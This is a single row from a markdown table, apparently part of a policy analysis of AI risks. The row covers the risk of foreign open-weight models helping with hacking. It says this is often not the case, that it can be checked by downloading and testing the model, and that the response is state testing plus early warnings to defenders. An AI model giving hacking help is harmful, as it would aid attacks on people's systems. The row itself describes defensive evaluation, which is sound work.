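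| Help with hacking from a foreign open-weight model | Often not | Yes, by downloading and testing the model | State testing and early warnings to defenders |
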